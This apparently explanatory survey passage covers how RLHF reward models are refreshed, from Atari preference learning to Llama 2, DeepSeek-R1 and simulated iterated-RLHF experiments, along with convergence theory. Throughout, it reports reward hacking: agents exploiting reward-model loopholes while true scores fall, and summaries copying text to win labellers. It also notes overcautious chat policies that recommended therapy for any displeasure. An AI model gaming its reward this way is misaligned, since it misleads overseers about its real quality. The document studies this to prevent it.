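1. The policy writes several responses to each prompt, and R2M collects its last-layer hidden states.
2. A small attention module combines these states with the reward model's own representation of the response, and a scoring layer produces the reward. The hidden states gain influence as training continues.
3. After the policy update, R2M treats the highest-scoring response in each group as preferred and the lowest-scoring one as rejected. It trains only the attention module and scoring layer on these pairs, with an extra loss term that spreads out the scores within a group.

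The reward model supplies its own labels, so its training involves bootstrapping. The table shows win rates with RLOO, a critic-free method similar to GRPO. The chat results are for Llama 3 8B and are adjusted for response length. The summary results are for Pythia 2.8B.

| Reward model | Chat | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 28.4% | 75.3% |
| Self-labelled updates to the scoring layer, without hidden states | 31.0% | 66.9% |
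| Hidden states, without updates | 24.4% | 50.6% |
| R2M | 34.5% | 81.6% |

Self-labelling alone helped on chat but hurt considerably on summaries. The hidden states alone hurt on both tasks, and on chat they did about as badly as random noise. R2M needed both the states and the training. On chat, the reward model's accuracy on a fixed test set also rose from 72.3% to 78.6%.

These results show that R2M produced a better reward model, but not that it did so by reducing lag. The test responses did not come from the changing policy, so the accuracy figures do not measure how well the reward model kept up with it. The accompanying theorem does not show a reduction in lag either. It bounds the reward model's error by the sum of two terms, one for how well the model represents a response and one for how far the policy's responses have shifted. R2M shrinks the first term and leaves the second unchanged.

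## Reward models updated with human labels, from Atari to chat assistants

The most direct way to keep a reward model current is to have people label the policy's latest outputs and retrain on those labels. This takes more labelling than reweighting old comparisons, but it covers behaviour that the old comparisons don't. Experiments on Atari games give good evidence that retraining on new labels can prevent lasting overoptimisation. The evidence from language models is weaker because developers who updated their reward models usually changed several other things at the same time.

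### Atari agents with labels only from the start

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots without access to the true reward. While the policy learned from the reward model's predictions, people compared pairs of short clips of the policy's behaviour, and the reward model trained on all the comparisons so far. The reward model assigned a reward to every moment of play and used the total for each clip to predict how likely a person was to prefer it.

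The reward changed as the reward model learned, so Christiano and colleagues chose policy-gradient algorithms, which had worked well on similar problems. They also rescaled the predicted rewards to a constant mean and spread. They halved the rate of label requests each time the number of training steps doubled.

To test whether the timing of the labels mattered, they also trained a version that collected all of its labels at the start, 5,500 for each Atari game and 700 for each robot task. A program supplied the labels by choosing the clip with the higher true reward, so there were no labelling errors. This version performed poorly. In Pong, it sometimes produced agents that avoided losing points but did not try to score, and rallies repeated the same sequence of events endlessly.

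Christiano and colleagues attribute this to changes in the situations the agent encounters as it learns, which left the reward model with only part of the true reward. An untrained Pong player loses many points and wins very few, so early clips contain much more information about losing than about winning. This probably explains the endless rallies. If so, more clips of untrained play would have helped much less than a few clips of better play.

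New labels were cheap in this setting. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels took about five hours of work, worth around $36 at the US minimum wage, while a day of computing for one Atari run cost about $25.

### A new agent with a finished reward model

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, extended the method to nine games and added recordings of an expert player. Their training loop worked as follows:

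1. The policy learns to imitate the expert and then plays some games.
2. An annotator compares 500 pairs of clips from these games, and the reward model trains on the results.
3. The policy plays and learns from the reward model's predictions for a fixed number of steps.
4. The annotator compares new pairs of clips from that period, and the reward model trains on the enlarged collection.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat, adding 6,300 labels over 50 million steps of play.

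The agent was a variant of DQN, so its critic had all three elements of the deadly triad, and the reward kept changing as well. Leaving rewards out of the replay buffer reduced the resulting problems. The current reward model scored each past experience when the agent trained on it, so old experiences never carried outdated rewards, although the critic's estimates could still reflect them for a while. Ibarz and colleagues concluded that reward learning worked about as well with this agent as with the earlier policy-gradient one.

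They then took the reward model from the best run on each game, froze it and trained a new agent from scratch. No new agent did significantly better than agents trained alongside their reward models, even though starting with a reward model trained on thousands of labels, including many on skilled play, should have made learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agent did much worse, with the predicted reward rising dramatically while the true score collapsed.

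The new agents had found loopholes, behaviours that the reward model scored highly but that lowered the game score. During joint training, annotators can mark such behaviour as bad once it becomes common, but a frozen reward model gets no new labels. The critic can also make a small loophole more attractive, because it adds up the excess reward from all the later steps at which the agent could repeat the behaviour.

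Labels on one agent's mistakes therefore did not stop the next agent from exploiting the reward model. Baldo and colleagues found the same with counselling replies. Ibarz and colleagues also saw exploitation during joint training, where scores dropped temporarily while the predicted reward rose, especially when labels were noisy. The exploitation persisted only when the reward model was frozen.

Their comparison leaves some doubt about how much of the protection came from the new labels. Like Ackermann and colleagues, they ran no control in which the reward model kept retraining on old labels alone, and that retraining might also have closed some loopholes.

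Most of the labels in these experiments came from a program that knew the true score. With human labels, the agents did clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. The annotators had tried to encourage promising exploration, but their choices created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", which trapped the agent in repetitive behaviour. New labels can correct a reward model that doesn't match its annotators' judgements, but they can't correct mistakes in those judgements.

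### Online and offline labels for text

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the method to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. Two tasks were to continue a passage from a book in a positive or vividly descriptive style, and two were to summarise Reddit posts or news articles. Labellers chose the best of four responses.

With offline collection, all the labels for the reward model covered responses from the original language model. With online collection, labellers also judged the policy's responses as it trained, and the reward model was retrained 19 times during the run. The number of labels required before episode n was

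N₀ + (N − N₀) [ 1 − (1 − n/T)² ]

where N₀ is the initial number of labels, N the final number and T the total of 2 million episodes. This schedule called for 19% of the additional labels in the first tenth of training and 75% in the first half. Retraining took place at evenly spaced label counts, so it also happened more often early in the run.

Each retraining of the reward model started from the original language model and used all the labels collected so far. Ziegler and colleagues also rescaled every reward model so that its scores for the original model's responses had mean 0 and variance 1. This puts successive reward models on a common scale, so a new one is less likely to make the predictions of PPO's value network out of date. Successive reward models can still give the current policy's responses very different scores.

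The table shows how often people preferred the online policy's responses to those of an offline policy with the same number of labels.

| Task | Labels | Online policy preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Positive continuations | 5,000 | 50% |
| Descriptive continuations | 5,000 | 52% |
| Reddit summaries | 60,000 | 64% |
| News summaries | 60,000 | 65% |

The paper's introduction gives a higher figure for Reddit summaries, 71%. Online labels made no real difference on the style tasks. Those tasks needed little data, and Ziegler and colleagues adjusted the KL penalty to keep the policy at a set, modest distance from the original model, so the original labels may have stayed relevant.

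The gains on summaries are less certain than they look, because each policy came from a single training run. On Reddit posts, people preferred an online policy with 30,000 labels to one with 60,000 in 60% of comparisons. More labels should not make a policy worse, so chance alone can apparently produce differences almost as large as the advantage of online collection. The agreement between the two summarisation tasks makes a real benefit more likely but does not prove it.

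People's preference for the online summaries also does not prove that the summaries were good. The policy mostly copied whole sentences from the source. On Reddit posts, labellers preferred its output to human-written summaries 96% of the time, and Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some labellers treated copying as a quick sign of accuracy. Online collection made such shortcuts harder to catch because labels had to come back quickly. By the time the labelling company identified a careless worker, the reward model might already have trained on that person's answers.

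The offline labels were collected under the same time pressure, although they did not need to be. So the comparison measures the benefit of fresher responses but leaves out the better quality control that slower offline labelling would have allowed.

Ziegler and colleagues recommended a compromise in which people label a batch of responses, the policy trains against a frozen reward model, and people then label responses from the new policy. This leaves time to check labels and makes faults easier to trace. They also tried to combine the policy and the reward model in one network, without success. The policy trained on 2 million episodes and the reward model on at most 60,000 labels, so the reward model needed repeated passes over the labels to maintain its performance, and this led to overfitting. Ibarz and colleagues had no success with shared weights in Atari either.

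### Weekly rounds at Anthropic

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) used batches of this kind for a chat assistant with 52 billion parameters. Crowdworkers talked to the assistant and chose between two responses at each turn. Roughly weekly for about five weeks, Anthropic added the latest comparisons to the old ones, trained new reward models and then trained new policies against them. Each reward model stayed fixed while its policy trained, so it could still become outdated as the policy changed.

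Bai and colleagues wanted new labels mainly because they had found the reward model less reliable at high scores. On held-out helpfulness data, the preference probabilities implied by its scores matched people's choices well overall, but accuracy dropped when both responses scored high.

Accuracy could have dropped even if these probabilities were correct. Two excellent responses usually have similar scores, and a model with correct probabilities is right only 55% of the time when the scores differ by 0.2 points. Bai and colleagues also point out that excellent responses are harder to tell apart and that the data contained few of them. New labels most directly address that shortage.

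In a second experiment, the researchers tested what happens under optimisation. They split the comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained a policy against one of them. The two models' scores agreed for about 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used in training gave the policy higher scores than the other did. Both models learned from the same kinds of responses, so they may have shared errors that this test could not detect, and the policy may have begun exploiting those errors before the scores diverged.

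The final reward model trained on responses from three sources. The table shows its accuracy on held-out comparisons from each.

| Source of the responses | Helpfulness comparisons | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 44,000 | 74% |
| Best of several samples, usually 16 | 52,000 | 70% |
| Policies from the weekly rounds | 22,000 | 67% |

The reward model was least accurate on the newest responses, even though it had trained on that kind of data. Updating a reward model with new labels can give it relevant examples, but close decisions between good responses can still be hard.

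Crowdworkers clearly preferred the assistant trained with the weekly data to the version without it. But that assistant's training also used about 20% more comparisons, a reward model that could read longer conversations, and more PPO updates per batch. Bai and colleagues therefore ran a controlled experiment with two policies trained with identical settings. Each policy's reward model learned from about 44,000 comparisons. One set came entirely from the starting model, while the other had about 15,000 from each of the three sources. Crowdworkers again clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixed data.

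This is good evidence that newer, better responses make comparisons more useful, even when the number of labels is fixed. It is weaker evidence that weekly updating helps. Only a third of the mixed set came from the weekly policies, and some or all of the gain could have come from the best-of-several samples, which require no reinforcement learning. The policies also trained on partly different prompts, because many prompts came from the comparisons. The pool of crowdworkers changed over the project too, and Bai and colleagues expected that its quality had improved.

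Even the final reward model overestimated how strongly people would prefer the trained policy. Much of the error arose because the reward model scored the policy in different kinds of conversations from the ones people judged. During training, the policy added one response to a conversation that other models had written, whereas crowdworkers talked to the tested models from beginning to end. A reward model with recent labels can therefore still score the policy in situations unlike those in which people evaluate it.

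The type of comparison also mattered. To collect data on harmlessness, crowdworkers tried to provoke the assistant and chose the more harmful of two responses. The reward model could therefore learn what to avoid, but very little about how to handle a sensitive request well. At an earlier stage of the project, many policies recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. These policies had reached the top of the labelled data's score range for harmlessness but not for helpfulness. Bai and colleagues planned to have people choose the best response instead, because more labels of the old kind would not have supplied the missing information.

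### Fresh labels before each round of Llama 2

Meta used a similar schedule at a much larger scale. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that annotators supplied new comparisons every week, more than 1.4 million in total. They wrote their own prompts and usually chose between responses from two variants of the model. Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and one for safety, and produced five successive versions of the chat model.

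The report gives critic lag as the reason for collecting new labels before each round. As the chat model improved, its responses changed, and a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" if it never trains on the new kind. Meta also kept older, publicly available comparisons in the training data, because it saw no harm from them and thought they might help prevent reward hacking, in which a policy exploits flaws in its reward.

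Using only recent data caused a problem for the policy itself. Up to the fourth version, Meta generated several responses, selected the one the reward model scored highest, and trained the chat model to imitate it. The third version learned only from the second version's samples and became worse at writing rhyming poetry. Meta says it fixed this by including the best samples from all earlier versions, but it gives no figures.

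To check for overoptimisation, Meta also scored the chat models with a more general reward model trained on public comparisons. Its scores did not diverge from those of Meta's own reward models, and Meta suggests that repeatedly updating those models may have helped. The check is imperfect because Meta's reward models were also trained on public comparisons and could have shared some of the general model's errors. A parallel run with a frozen reward model would have tested directly whether the updates helped.

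GPT-4 and human raters were less favourable than Meta's reward models. GPT-4 still preferred the final version to ChatGPT, with a win rate above 60%. In a human evaluation with different prompts, the largest model won 36% of comparisons with ChatGPT and tied 31.5%, so the two were about even.

### Newer labels or more labels

Successive models at Anthropic and Meta improved as the companies refreshed their reward models, but this does not show how much the refreshing contributed. Each round also added more labels and new prompts, and Meta changed its training algorithm between versions. Meta found that its reward models' accuracy was still rising with the amount of data, so the reward models might have improved even if every new comparison had been between old responses.

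The same difficulty affects smaller projects. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes two rounds in which people asked an agent in a simulated world to build towers and then judged its behaviour. The second reward model trained on data from both rounds, so it had more labels as well as newer ones. The paper does not settle how best to alternate between training and collecting feedback.

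A cleaner experiment would have the same people label two equal-sized sets of responses to the same prompts, one from the starting policy and one from the latest policy. Copies of the same policy would then train against the two resulting reward models, with several runs for each, and people would make new judgements of which policies did better. Ziegler and colleagues came closest with text, but they trained only one policy for each condition.

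Atari results alone cannot fill the gap, because an untrained player rarely reaches the situations that matter later in a game, while a language model can already write reasonable responses before reinforcement learning begins. Early labels on its responses may therefore remain useful for longer, as they apparently did on the style tasks.

Better experiments are rare partly because of cost. The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes repeated rounds of human labelling as effective but expensive and time-consuming. With simulated labellers, researchers can afford to vary one part of the procedure at a time.

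### Avoiding or limiting learned rewards

DeepSeek, by contrast, used no neural reward models for mathematics, coding and logic tasks. It used rules to check the final answers to mathematical problems and test cases to check code. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that the company had seen policies exploit neural reward models during large-scale training, and that retraining these models would have required substantial computing power and complicated the process.

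DeepSeek used these rewards to train R1-Zero, the project's first reasoning model, for 10,400 steps. It replaced the KL reference with the latest policy every 400 steps, similar to the resets that helped Ackermann and colleagues. The reward did not need updating, because the correct answer to a problem stays the same however the policy changes.

DeepSeek used learned rewards to train DeepSeek-R1 on general requests, because the helpfulness of an ordinary chat response cannot be checked with rules. It trained the helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs of responses. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, judged each pair four times, with the order of the responses randomised to reduce bias, and DeepSeek kept only pairs with a clear difference in average score. It trained a separate safety reward model on responses labelled safe or unsafe.

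DeepSeek used these rewards for only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its second stage of reinforcement learning, because training on them for longer could lead to reward hacking. In one run, the helpfulness reward rose while performance on Codeforces, a set of programming contests, fell. Optimising the reward therefore damaged another skill, although a programming score does not measure whether ordinary responses also became less helpful.

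The report explains why DeepSeek limited its use of reward models, but it does not compare that choice with updating them regularly. Regular new labels might have allowed longer training, but would have required the extra work DeepSeek wanted to avoid. Rule-based checks can also supply labels for a reward model or critic that continues to learn, so the two approaches can be combined.

The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes a related conflict between preferences and reasoning in a language model. The team trained a reward model on human preferences, then optimised the policy with GRPO and a relatively strong KL penalty. Doing this after training on checkable problems slightly weakened the model's reasoning. The team therefore mixed both kinds of task in every batch, which preserved the gains from each.

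*Rufus-Air* (2026) describes a recipe that requires no new human preference labels. An existing open reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, scored the policy's responses, with a penalty for length. The prompts came from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset for helpful and harmless assistants, but the reinforcement learning did not use the dataset's preference labels. The developers tracked the reward-model score on a separate set of prompts and released the checkpoint from iteration 29. Testing on new prompts can reveal a policy that has overfitted its training prompts, but finding errors in the reward model itself requires another source of judgement.

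## Four simulated rounds of retraining the reward model

Simulated labels cost very little, so researchers can repeat the cycle of labelling, retraining and policy training while changing one part at a time. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) did this for four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* to test whether retraining eliminates overoptimisation, delays it, or lets the policy exploit a new error each time. Retraining reduced overoptimisation considerably, but some remained. Policies that had already overoptimised often failed to recover, even with a newer reward model.

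### The procedure

The policy was a 410-million-parameter version of Pythia, fine-tuned on example answers from AlpacaFarm, a public collection of instructions. The reward models had 70 million parameters in most experiments and 160 million in others. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters supplied the labels and judged the results. Each round had four steps:

1. The latest policy writes two responses to each of 1,000 prompts.
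2. The gold model marks the better response in each pair.
3. A new reward model trains on some or all of the labels collected so far. It starts from the same pretrained model every time.
4. The policy trains with PPO for 6,000 steps.

Wolf and colleagues scored the policy on 2,000 other prompts every 300 steps. They ran nearly every configuration with eight random seeds instead of the usual three, so their results depend less on chance.

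They tested three choices:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Which labels to train on | The newest 1,000; all labels so far; a sample of constant size, drawn equally from every round |
| Which reward to maximise | The newest reward model's score; the mean or the lowest score of all reward models so far; the score of one model with their averaged parameters |
| Where the policy starts | The original fine-tuned model; the latest policy; a blend of the two |

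The KL penalty was very weak. With a coefficient of 0.0001, a policy at a KL divergence of 200 loses only 0.02 points of reward on average. The penalty therefore did little to limit overoptimisation, so the failures were probably more severe than they would be with an ordinary penalty.

The models are also tiny by current standards. Wolf and colleagues justify the small policy by citing Gao and colleagues, who found that policy size barely affected overoptimisation. But Gao and colleagues tested only two policies, both larger than this one. The gold model provides both the training labels and the evaluation scores, so the simulation leaves out the inconsistency and shortcuts of human labellers.

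### Pooled, sampled and replaced labels

To compare ways of using the labels, Wolf and colleagues restarted the policy from the original model in every round and used only the newest reward model. In the first round, the gold score dropped sharply beyond a KL divergence of about 200 and fell below zero. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at those divergences, whichever labels the reward model was trained on. Pooling all the labels worked best, especially at divergences between 50 and 200. The gap between the reward model's score and the gold score narrowed each round, but the gains flattened after about the third.

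Three comparisons help to separate the freshness of the labels from their number.

| Comparison | Labels per reward model | Main difference | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round against fourth round with newest labels only | 1,000 each | Age of the responses | Newest labels, by a wide margin at high KL |
| Newest labels against a sample from all rounds | 1,000 each | Mixture of ages | Sample, slightly |
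| Sample against all labels, in the fourth round | 1,000 and 4,000 | Number of labels | All labels |

The first comparison is close to the controlled experiment that the work with human labels lacks. The two reward models had the same number of labels, both policies started from the same model, and the published algorithm uses the same prompts in every round. This is good evidence that newer responses help even without more labels, although the version with only the newest labels had four seeds instead of eight.

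Wolf and colleagues attribute the advantage of pooling to the larger dataset, which fits the small difference between the sample and the newest labels. But they did not train a reward model on 4,000 labels for the original policy's responses, so it is unclear how much of the pooled result would have come from just collecting more labels at the start.

The number of labels may also matter more here than in a large company's training. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. The threshold may differ here, but going from 1,000 labels to 4,000 probably helps much more than an extra 3,000 would help a developer who already has a million.

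The ordinary sample could include several pairs of responses to the same prompt, but this repetition explains little of its disadvantage. A version that included each prompt exactly once did only slightly better, mainly at divergences between 100 and 250.

### The gap that remained

Every method still showed some overoptimisation after four rounds. To see where the reward model went wrong, Wolf and colleagues rescaled its scores and the gold scores to the same mean and variance, then compared the two distributions using the maximum mean discrepancy. The distributions became more alike as the policy approached the kind of responses in the newest training data, then diverged again as it moved further away, most rapidly in the first round.

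Critic lag would look like this within a single round, because the reward model stays frozen for all 6,000 steps. However, the statistic doesn't depend on which response received which score. Two models that ranked the same responses in opposite orders could have identical distributions, so the reward model can be inaccurate even when the discrepancy is low.

Gao and colleagues had predicted that repeated rounds would correct only some errors. New labels should reduce errors on unfamiliar responses, because the reward model can now learn from the ones the policy has written. New labels should not remove the winner's curse. It could explain a remaining gap between the reward model's score and the gold score, but not a fall in the gold score.

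### Combining old and new reward models

Another way to use earlier rounds is to keep the old reward models. With 70 million parameters per model, averaging their scores or parameters was not clearly better than using the newest model alone. With 160 million, using either the mean or the lowest score improved results substantially, and both came close to training on pooled labels by the fourth round.

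Unlike the ensembles of Coste and colleagues, whose members all trained on the same data, these ensembles had members trained on responses from different policies. An old member could therefore still make an error that later labels had corrected. Suppose the first reward model gives a stock phrase 3 points, and the next three, trained on labels for that phrase, each give it −1. The mean is 0, which cancels part of the correction. Taking the lowest score gives −1, but it also preserves any member's mistakenly low score for a good response.

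The methods also differ in how much compute they need. By the fourth round, an ensemble has to run four reward models on every response. Averaging the parameters produces a single model, so only one has to run. Pooling the labels makes reward-model training longer but adds no compute to policy training.

### Restarting or continuing the policy

Restarting from the original fine-tuned model was the most reliable choice. Policies that continued from the previous round overoptimised again in the second round, and their average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Restarted policies that used sampled labels, as those runs did, improved in every round.

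Wolf and colleagues also tried a compromise that blends the parameters of two models:

next starting policy = (1 − η) × previous starting policy + η × newly trained policy

Blending with η = 1 is the same as continuing. Blending steadily improved the average result and worked better with a larger reward model, but it did not recover the runs that had overoptimised most.

A continued policy can fail for two reasons. One is reward-model error, where the new reward model still overrates bad responses and training keeps reinforcing them. The other is a loss of entropy, meaning the policy's responses have become less varied. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce responses that the policy produces, and a very narrow policy may not produce any better ones.

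Suppose a policy chooses between a good response and a bad one, and produces the good one with probability p. The average policy-gradient update is proportional to

p(1 − p) × (reward for the good response − reward for the bad one)

If p is 20%, the first factor is 0.16. If overoptimisation has reduced p to 0.01%, the factor is about 0.0001, so the update is 1,600 times smaller. With batches of 256 responses, the policy at 20% produces the good response about 51 times per batch, while the policy at 0.01% produces it in only about one batch in 40. Recovery would therefore be very slow even with a perfect reward model.

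The two causes should look different during training. With reward-model error, the reward model's score rises while the gold score stalls or falls. With low entropy, both scores may barely change, even if the two models agree about every response. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failed recoveries to low entropy, but they plot only scores and KL divergence, so their explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

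The causes can also reinforce each other. A policy with little variety generates pairs of nearly identical responses, and labels on these pairs give the next reward model little information about better alternatives. Restarting the policy restores its variety and removes the habits it learned from earlier reward models, but also discards any useful behaviour it had learned.

*RLoop* (2025) describes a similar narrowing on reasoning tasks. The training reward rose for more than 700 steps, but from about step 140 accuracy on unfamiliar problems stagnated or fell, as did pass@k, which measures how often at least one of k attempts is correct. *RLoop* proposes gathering varied solutions from throughout a training run, using them to build a better starting policy, and beginning the next run from there. This keeps some of what the policy has learned without continuing from its narrow final state.

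Ackermann and colleagues got better results while training the same policy through several stages, so continuing does not always cause trouble. Their penalty was much stronger, so their policies had probably suffered less damage by the end of each stage. Wolf and colleagues likewise stress early stopping when the policy does not restart from the original model. Retraining the reward model more often might also help, by correcting it before the policy has narrowed.

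### When repeated retraining converges

Each new reward model changes the policy, and the policy's new responses then change the next reward model. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) worked out when such loops stabilize. In one example, a bank predicts that a customer may default and therefore charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. They call this kind of prediction performative because it influences the outcome it is meant to predict.

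A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data it produces gives the same model. For a reward model, those data are the responses of a policy trained against it. A stable reward model is therefore the best fit to that policy's responses, though it can still be inaccurate if it is too simple.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

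Here ε limits how far the data can shift when the model's parameters change by one unit, and the smoothness β limits how fast the gradient of the loss can change. The strong convexity γ is the loss's minimum curvature, which measures how firmly the data determine the best parameters. In this section, β is not the KL coefficient and γ is not the discount factor. Each retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so the distance shrinks whenever this factor is below 1.

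A one-dimensional example shows both possibilities. The model predicts a single number θ, and the outcome is then 1 + εθ. With squared loss, β equals γ, so the threshold is ε = 1. Each retraining replaces θ with 1 + εθ. Starting from 0, the predictions are:

- **ε = 0.5:** 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, approaching 2.
- **ε = 1.5:** 1, 2.5, 4.75, 8.125 and so on, growing without limit.

The second case has a stable value, −2, but every retraining moves the prediction further from it. The gap grows much as it does for the two-state critic in the deadly triad, although here the targets are real outcomes instead of the model's own estimates.

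### A retraining cycle in a reward model

A reward model that could represent preferences exactly would have the same best fit in every round, given enough varied data. The loop can become unstable when the reward model is too simple to fit all responses well and must fit some at the expense of others.

The simulation uses the earlier answer-length example, in which true quality is L − L²/8, L is the length in hundreds of words, and the reward model is a straight line in L. If the training answers are spread evenly around an average length L, the line has slope 1 − L/4. The original policy averages 50 words. Suppose training adds 400 words to that average for each point of slope, each round restarts from the original policy, and the reward model is fitted only to the newest labels.

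1. Labels on 50-word answers give a slope of 0.875. Training adds 350 words, so the policy reaches 400 words, the best length.
2. Around 400 words, slightly longer answers are no better on average than slightly shorter ones. The new slope is 0, and the restarted policy stays at 50 words.
3. Labels on 50-word answers bring the slope back to 0.875, and the cycle repeats.

If training adds only 200 words per point of slope, the average length goes from 225 words to 138, then 181, then 159, and settles near 167. A stronger KL penalty would have this kind of effect, because it makes the policy respond less to the same change in reward. But the policy also stays further from the best length.

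### How old labels stabilise the loop

Pooling labels across rounds can stop the 400-word cycle without weakening the policy's response. In the second round, half the labels cover answers of about 50 words and half cover answers of about 400. These answers average 225 words, which gives a slope of 0.4375. The restarted policy then lengthens its answers by 175 words, which also brings them to 225. The third round's labels therefore leave the pooled average unchanged, and the loop has settled.

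*Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) proves more generally that, under its assumptions, retraining on the average of the two latest datasets tolerates feedback about 15% stronger than retraining on the latest alone. In the paper's simulation of loan applicants who adapt to a credit-scoring model, using two datasets instead of one nearly halved the change in the model's loss when applicants reacted to the model. Using more datasets reduced the change further, but by progressively smaller amounts.

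Keeping old data also helps if the data don't change with the model. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that fixing a share α of the data reduces the factor εβ/γ to (1 − α)εβ/γ. If half the data were fixed, a factor of 1.5 would become 0.75. The public comparisons that Meta kept in its Llama 2 training data may have had a similar effect.

These proofs do not depend on the extra labels that pooling provides, so they identify a separate benefit of keeping old data. That benefit appears to have been small in the four-round experiment, since sampled labels did only slightly better than the newest ones.

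Sometimes no single stable model exists. Suppose the outcome is 1 whenever the prediction is at most 0.5, and 0 otherwise. A model retrained on only the latest outcome alternates between predicting 0 and 1 forever. A model retrained on all outcomes so far predicts 1, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5, 0.6 and so on, approaching 0.5.

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) proves that a random mixture of the models from all rounds can be stable, however the data change in response to the models. This holds if the retraining method has no regret, meaning that its average loss approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. Retraining on all past data achieves this for some common losses. The guarantee applies to the mixture, not to the latest model, and a stable mixture may still predict poorly.

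### Why neural reward models fall outside the theory

Neural reward models do not meet the conditions of the 2020 proof. Their loss is not convex in their parameters, so different parameter values can fit the labels equally well. Even for a linear reward model, the Bradley-Terry loss flattens as the predicted preference approaches 100%, so its curvature has no lower bound above zero unless training penalizes large parameters.

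The policy's response causes another problem. As Wolf and colleagues point out, a small change in the reward model can greatly change the policy that PPO produces. If training fully optimises a reward r with KL coefficient β, the probability of each response becomes proportional to

π₀(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β)

Suppose two responses were equally likely at the start and their scores now differ by 0.01. With β = 0.05, the optimal policy chooses the higher-scoring one 55% of the time. With β = 0.0001, the value in the four-round experiment, it does so almost always. If retraining then reversed the difference, the optimal policy would switch almost completely to the other response. PPO may not switch that completely in 6,000 steps, but a weak penalty still makes the data much more sensitive to the reward model.

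Khorsandi and colleagues state their conditions in terms of predictions instead of parameters, so the loss need not be convex in the network's parameters. They still require that similar predictions produce similar data. Their proof also assumes that a weighted average of any two possible models is itself a possible model, which is generally untrue for a network with a fixed number of parameters.

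Restarting the policy each round brings the procedure closer to the theory of Perdomo and colleagues, which assumes that deploying the same model always produces the same data. This is roughly true, apart from randomness in training, if every policy starts from the same point. If the policy continues from round to round, its responses also depend on all the earlier reward models.

The 2020 guarantee for finite data also requires a number of examples that grows exponentially with the number of features describing each example, and a thousand comparisons of written responses are far too few.

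Violating these conditions removes the guarantee, as *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes, but retraining may still work. In their credit-scoring simulation, Perdomo and colleagues also tested a version that takes one gradient step per round. It converged when applicants responded weakly, even though none of the tested settings met its theoretical condition. The flattening after three rounds in the experiment by Wolf and colleagues could likewise mean that the reward models were approaching a stable one, or it could reflect the limited capacity of a small reward model, but four rounds are too few to tell.

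## Reward model and policy updated on every batch

Wolf and colleagues trained a new reward model in each of four rounds. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) updated both the reward model and the policy much more often, after every 64 preference labels. Combined with a method for choosing informative comparisons, this matched ordinary RLHF with a tenth of the labels. Training collapsed partway through in earlier methods that updated both networks this often. Adding a small constant to the policy's training signal prevented the collapse, although its cause is unclear.

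### Three refresh intervals

The policy was a 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma, Google's family of open models, after supervised training but before any RLHF. A reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback simulated the raters. It scored two responses, turned the scores into a preference probability with the Bradley-Terry formula, and chose between them at random according to that probability. This made the labels noisy, so a response that scored one point higher still lost 27% of its comparisons.

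The simulated rater also measured the results. The trained policy and the starting policy each answered 1,000 new prompts, always choosing the most probable next token. The win rate is the average probability that the rater prefers the trained policy's response to the starting policy's. The starting policy scores 50% against itself, and a policy whose responses were all one point better would score 73%. As in the gold-model experiments, this measure cannot detect responses that exploit the rater's own errors.

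Asghari and colleagues compared three refresh intervals.

| | Offline | Periodic | Online |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the reward model is refreshed | Never | Every 400 batches (25,600 choices) | Every batch (64 choices) |
| Which policy writes the labelled responses | Starting policy | Starting policy, then the policy from the previous period | Current policy |
| How the reward model is refreshed | Not applicable | Retrained from its initial parameters on all choices so far | One update from its latest parameters |
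| Where the policy resumes | Not applicable | Starting policy | Latest policy |

The periodic version pools labels and restarts the policy, the combination that worked best for Wolf and colleagues. From 200,000 choices, it trains about eight reward models, while the online version makes 3,125 small updates to a single reward model.

Both alternatives did much better than offline training. Asghari and colleagues say that periodic training improves as the period shrinks, but that training new models so often takes too much compute. They report results only for a 400-batch period.

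The online and offline versions differ in more than the refresh interval. For every 64 labels, the online policy takes two training steps on a total of 512 ordered pairs of responses, whereas the offline policy takes one step on 128. The online version also selects some pairs by their reward scores and adds the constant that prevents collapse. The offline version has its own advantage, since it saves the policy every 160 steps and keeps the copy with the best win rate on a separate set of prompts. The results therefore favour the online recipe as a whole, but they do not isolate the effect of the interval.

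### One online update

Each batch proceeds as follows:

1. The current policy writes 16 responses to each of 64 prompts.
2. The rater compares two of the 16, picked at random.
3. The reward model takes one training step on the 64 choices, using the usual Bradley-Terry loss.
4. The updated reward model scores all 16 responses. The policy takes a step on two pairs per prompt: the labelled pair, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses.
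5. The policy writes 16 responses to each of 64 new prompts and takes a second step without new labels. This time it uses the highest- and lowest-scoring responses and the second-highest and second-lowest.

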